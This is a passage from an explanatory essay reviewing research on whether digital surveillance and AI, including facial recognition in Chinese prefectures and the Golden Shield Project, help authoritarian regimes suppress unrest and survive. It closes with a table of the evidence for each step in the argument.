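They then asked whether a regime became safer when it increased its own digital repression. This is more informative than comparing regimes with one another, because North Korea may be both durable and repressive online for reasons that predate the internet. The estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant, but with so few collapses, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest average level of digital repression in the data,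 behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, yet protesters brought it down in 2011.

Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression reduced protest. When a regime's digital repression index rose by one unit, its chance of facing any protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Torture and political killings increased, which suggests that governments used digital tools to find people to punish violently.

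Fewer protests may do little to help a regime survive. According to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, protests unseated 10 of the 44 dictatorships that fell between 2000 and 2017. A drop from 58% to 53% in the share of years with a protest is a relative drop of about 9%. If collapses through protest fell in the same proportion, a regime's total risk of losing power would fall by only about 2%, from 3.7% a year to a little over 3.6%. Another 19 regimes lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. Even if digital repression also reduced those losses by 9%, the risk would still be about 3.5%. Researchers could not reliably detect a change that small with any existing dataset.

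### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

Researchers can learn more from unrest in Chinese cities than from the collapse of regimes, because unrest is far more common. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. (The later study of censorship software has the same title but different authors.)

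They measured unrest using a database of events that software had extracted from news reports. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

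About 18 more unrest events in a prefecture in one quarter, an increase of one standard deviation, led police to sign roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, an increase of 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

A factory closure, however, might cause both a protest and a new police budget. To rule out such explanations, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can keep people at home or add to their grievances. They used a statistical procedure to find combinations of 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, that predicted unrest in a prefecture on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Police presumably don't buy facial recognition because of the weather, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest is probably the reason. Measured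 this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

They also used the weather to see whether the technology worked. They could not simply compare prefectures with more and less of it, because the ones with the most unrest buy the most. They looked instead at how strongly each prefecture reacted to weather that favours unrest. In simplified form, with everything in standard deviations,

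unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI + other factors

Here *AI* measures how much facial recognition the police had already bought, compared with the average. In a prefecture with an average amount, weather one standard deviation more favourable than normal raises unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without facial recognition software made no clear difference.

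The size of the effect is quite uncertain, as the margin of error on the basic estimate runs from almost no reduction to about half. Police also chose how much software to buy, so something else about the heavy buyers might explain why they had less unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition bought by bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which suggests that the cities with more police software were not just richer or better run. Past unrest and local leaders' career prospects did not explain the pattern either. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently. This suggests that heavy buyers were not just better at keeping unrest out of the news.

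This is good evidence that facial recognition helped police suppress unrest. It does not show that anyone learned anything about policy, because the data do not include what people were angry about or whether the city addressed it. Police departments that bought the software did reorganise around it, later hiring fewer officers and putting a larger share of the new ones at desks. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

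The China Dissent Monitor has found that the number of protests in China keeps rising, which could happen even if the software works. If grievances double and the software prevents a quarter of the resulting protests, the total still rises by half.

Companies' exports may spread the effect to other countries. Two years after a first police contract that followed local unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, and such contracts tripled the likelihood that a company would begin exporting. Carrozza and colleagues think foreign buyers may gain more from AI than China does. China had neighbourhood committees and local police stations watching people long before it had AI, while a government that is only now becoming authoritarian can buy a surveillance system without first building such a network.

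### Surveillance in place of welfare

Rulers who can identify their opponents may have less reason to please everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, divides discontented people into a few radicals, who will organise a protest, and a much larger number of moderates, who might join one. A ruler who can't tell the two groups apart can keep the moderates from joining a protest by giving everybody something, such as better schools or pensions, but one who can identify the radicals can arrest them instead.

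Suppose 10,000 people in a county dislike the government, and ten of them could organise a protest. The county can spend 1 million yuan on a clinic that would keep most of the 10,000 from joining a protest, or it can have the police watch and detain suspects at 20,000 yuan each. If the police have a list of 500 suspects, repression costs 10 million yuan, so the county builds the clinic. If new databases cut the list to 20, repression costs 400,000 yuan, so the county chooses repression, and the 10,000 get no clinic and still dislike the government.

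Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase, finished in some places by 2005, linked databases of residents to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send someone to stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras in about 660 counties, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

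Because counties got the system at different times, Xu could compare changes in the ones that had it with changes in the ones that did not:

effect = change in counties with the system − change in counties without it

If police spending rose by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, for example, the system's estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. Xu applied this method to about 2,860 counties, using local budgets from 1994 to 2007 and records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Surveillance increased public security spending and arrests of activists, and reduced welfare provision, agricultural investment and other public goods. Xu concludes that citizens are worse off when a dictatorship gets better information.

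The main weakness is that the counties may have differed in other ways. About 40 prefectures finished the first phase early and won ministry awards for it, so their police may already have been unusually well organised. Chinese ministries also tend to choose richer places for pilots, whose budgets may have been changing for other reasons. Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties got the cameras, and used several methods to make the groups more comparable, but those methods can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. The spending figures also include ordinary policing and end before modern facial recognition came into use.

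Xu's argument is also specifically about information on who might cause trouble, which the Golden Shield helped police gather. Cities use complaint hotlines to learn what is wrong, and a government that knows a lot about potential troublemakers may care less about finding that out. In the experiment where an invented man asked county governments for welfare, a hint of collective action raised the reply rate from 32% to 42%. If police could identify and stop anyone trying to organise, the ten-point increase would probably disappear, because officials would have less to fear from ignoring the request.

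The other 32% suggests that officials also have reasons to answer people who pose no threat, such as wanting a good evaluation. A ruler who depends on tax revenue also needs working roads and reasonably healthy workers. Better surveillance may therefore weaken responsiveness most where officials responded mainly because they feared protest. Zero-Covid could have been such a case. Protests helped determine when the policy ended, so the lockdowns might have lasted longer if software had let police stop the first few gatherings.

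### Well-informed regimes that fell

The communist governments of Europe allow a rough test of whether information is enough to keep a government in power, because they collected so much of it and most fell at about the same time. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov compares several communist regimes, focusing mainly on Bulgaria and China. He argues that single-party regimes found ways to ease the dictator's dilemma. They gathered some information without people's consent, through the secret police and confidential reports by party officials and journalists. They also encouraged people to volunteer information by sending in complaints.

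Secret police can report on dissidents who never contact the government, but they are an expensive way to find out that a town has run short of meat. People will report the shortage themselves if they expect someone to fix it. In Bulgaria, complaints fell in the late 1980s, and Dimitrov takes this as a sign that people had stopped expecting help. An official who understood this could have treated the drop as a warning, but the party would still have needed money and goods to win people back, and the economy was failing.

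Dimitrov and the historian Joseph Sassoon had earlier compared Bulgaria with Saddam Hussein's Iraq. As Xu summarises it, Bulgaria's State Security collected more detailed information about individuals, which let it replace mass repression with surveillance and targeted arrests. Better information therefore went with less violence, but whether it helped the regime survive is harder to judge. Bulgaria's communists ruled for about 45 years, much longer than Saddam, but they lost power without an invasion. Saddam crushed large uprisings in 1991 and stayed in power until a foreign army removed him in 2003.

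East Germany is an even clearer case of a government falling despite extensive surveillance. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that by 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees and at least 500,000 informants in a population of about 16 million. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to save the government. More informants could not have changed the Soviet position or made the local commanders willing to shoot.

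China's leaders faced huge protests in the same year and did order the army to shoot. They also had a growing economy and did not depend on Soviet troops. Dimitrov points out that communist regimes have lasted longer on average than other dictatorships. Good information may be part of the reason, but these regimes also had disciplined parties that reached into every workplace, and there are too few cases to show how much each contributed.

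### Iran in January 2026

Iran's government has recently shown that a regime can survive a crisis without satisfying the public or controlling it with technology. After protests over its treatment of women began in 2022, it installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution.

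Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence. Its forces fired live ammunition, foreign militias helped them, and more than thirty thousand people may have died. The government may have used cameras or phone data to find particular protesters, but this surveillance did not stop crowds from gathering.

Iran's security forces obeyed their orders, unlike Romania's in 1989. When a crisis gets this far, such obedience probably matters more than how well the ruler understood the public a month earlier.

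Iran also shows a limit of measuring durability by whether a regime collapses. A government that kills thousands of protesters to stay in power counts as surviving that month, just like one that faced no protests because people were content. The killings may make the regime more fragile later, because relatives of the dead have a new reason to oppose it.

### Could AI make a regime almost impossible to overthrow?

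Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that governments might use powerful AI to repress people in ways that would be extremely hard to reform or overthrow. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Truex quotes, he argues that governments now depend on people, such as soldiers, to carry out repression, and "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI could replace these people and might have no such limits.

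This argument doesn't depend on what a regime learns about the public. If machines had guarded the streets of Leipzig, the East German government could have survived even if it had known nothing about public opinion. The main uncertainties are whether machines will be able to do what soldiers and police now do, and who will control them. A ruler who replaces an army with machines still has to trust the people who run them, and those people could stage a coup.

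Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, whom Truex interviewed about the essay, doubt that AI automatically favours either rulers or citizens. Governments and protesters both learned to use social media, which many people had expected to spread democracy. Roberts expects the same with AI. When people find out what the government is watching, they change their behaviour, so the government watches more, and people find another way around it. They may eventually also get angry about being watched.

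AI could also help citizens. Roberts suggests that ordinary people could have a few AI agents search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, or for material to use in a lawsuit against a local government. This work used to require an organisation, which the authorities could close down. Pan adds that many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, for example to remove some of their political restrictions.

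Roberts points out that a more accurate surveillance system might make fewer mistakes and so provoke less anger, which would strengthen the system. Pan thinks this may not happen in China, where officials have been willing to punish many innocent people to avoid missing one real threat. They might use better software to look for more threats instead. She also expects little opposition as long as most people's only experience of surveillance is less street crime. Dictatorships that rely on another country's AI models are also vulnerable because the supplier can cut off access.

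There is some evidence that people adapt to surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, because they watch themselves and one another. The effect fades as people get used to the cameras and better understand how risky it is to break the rules.

The existing studies support Roberts and Pan more than they support Amodei, but they can't refute him. They cover systems in which people still decided whom to arrest and made the arrests, and most of the data end by 2020. The software has improved enormously since then, so a police force could now get a much larger effect than Beraja and colleagues measured. People can also adapt only if they have some way of meeting or communicating that the government can't observe. If AI eliminates the last of these, or replaces the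 soldiers who might refuse to shoot, the history of earlier technologies will be a poor guide.

### From better information to a longer-lasting regime

AI can prolong a regime through learning only if it improves what officials know, officials use that knowledge to choose better policies, those policies make people more satisfied, and that satisfaction makes the regime less likely to fall. The repression route has fewer steps. AI has to reduce unrest, and less unrest has to make the regime less likely to fall.

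| Link | Best evidence so far | How well measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives officials better information | Automatic pollution monitors, which did not need AI, exposed large-scale underreporting | Well for pollution, poorly for private opinion |
| Better information leads to better policy | Beijing's own account of its hotline; the long delay in ending zero-Covid | Case studies that point in different directions |
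| Better policy makes people more satisfied | Trust in the central government fell after the Shanghai lockdown | Partly, but not for policies that AI helped to improve |
| Satisfaction makes collapse less likely | A few historical cases | Not measured for AI |
| AI reduces unrest | Facial recognition in Chinese prefectures | Measured, with a wide margin of error |
| Less unrest makes collapse less likely | Digital repression in dictatorships since 2001 | No clear effect within regimes |

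When a government learns about more problems, much of the benefit can be lost before it affects public support. Suppose software reveals 100 problems that a city's leaders would otherwise have missed. If the leaders act on 40 and solve 20, and residents notice and credit the government for half of those solutions, the software has led to ten improvements that might affect support for the regime. Finding 200 problems would lead to 20 such improvements only if the leaders had the time and money to act on 80.

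People can also become more satisfied without any change in policy. Some Chinese internet users did in Truex's experiment with the legislature's online comment system, though the effect may wear off once people notice that policy hasn't changed.

Researchers could measure much of how a government learns from complaints if it introduced new complaint software in randomly chosen cities a year before the others. They could count the problems each city discovered and fixed, then survey residents anonymously. They would still have to wait decades to find out whether any of this made the regime last longer, and they could not compare regime survival between cities because all the cities would belong to the same regime.
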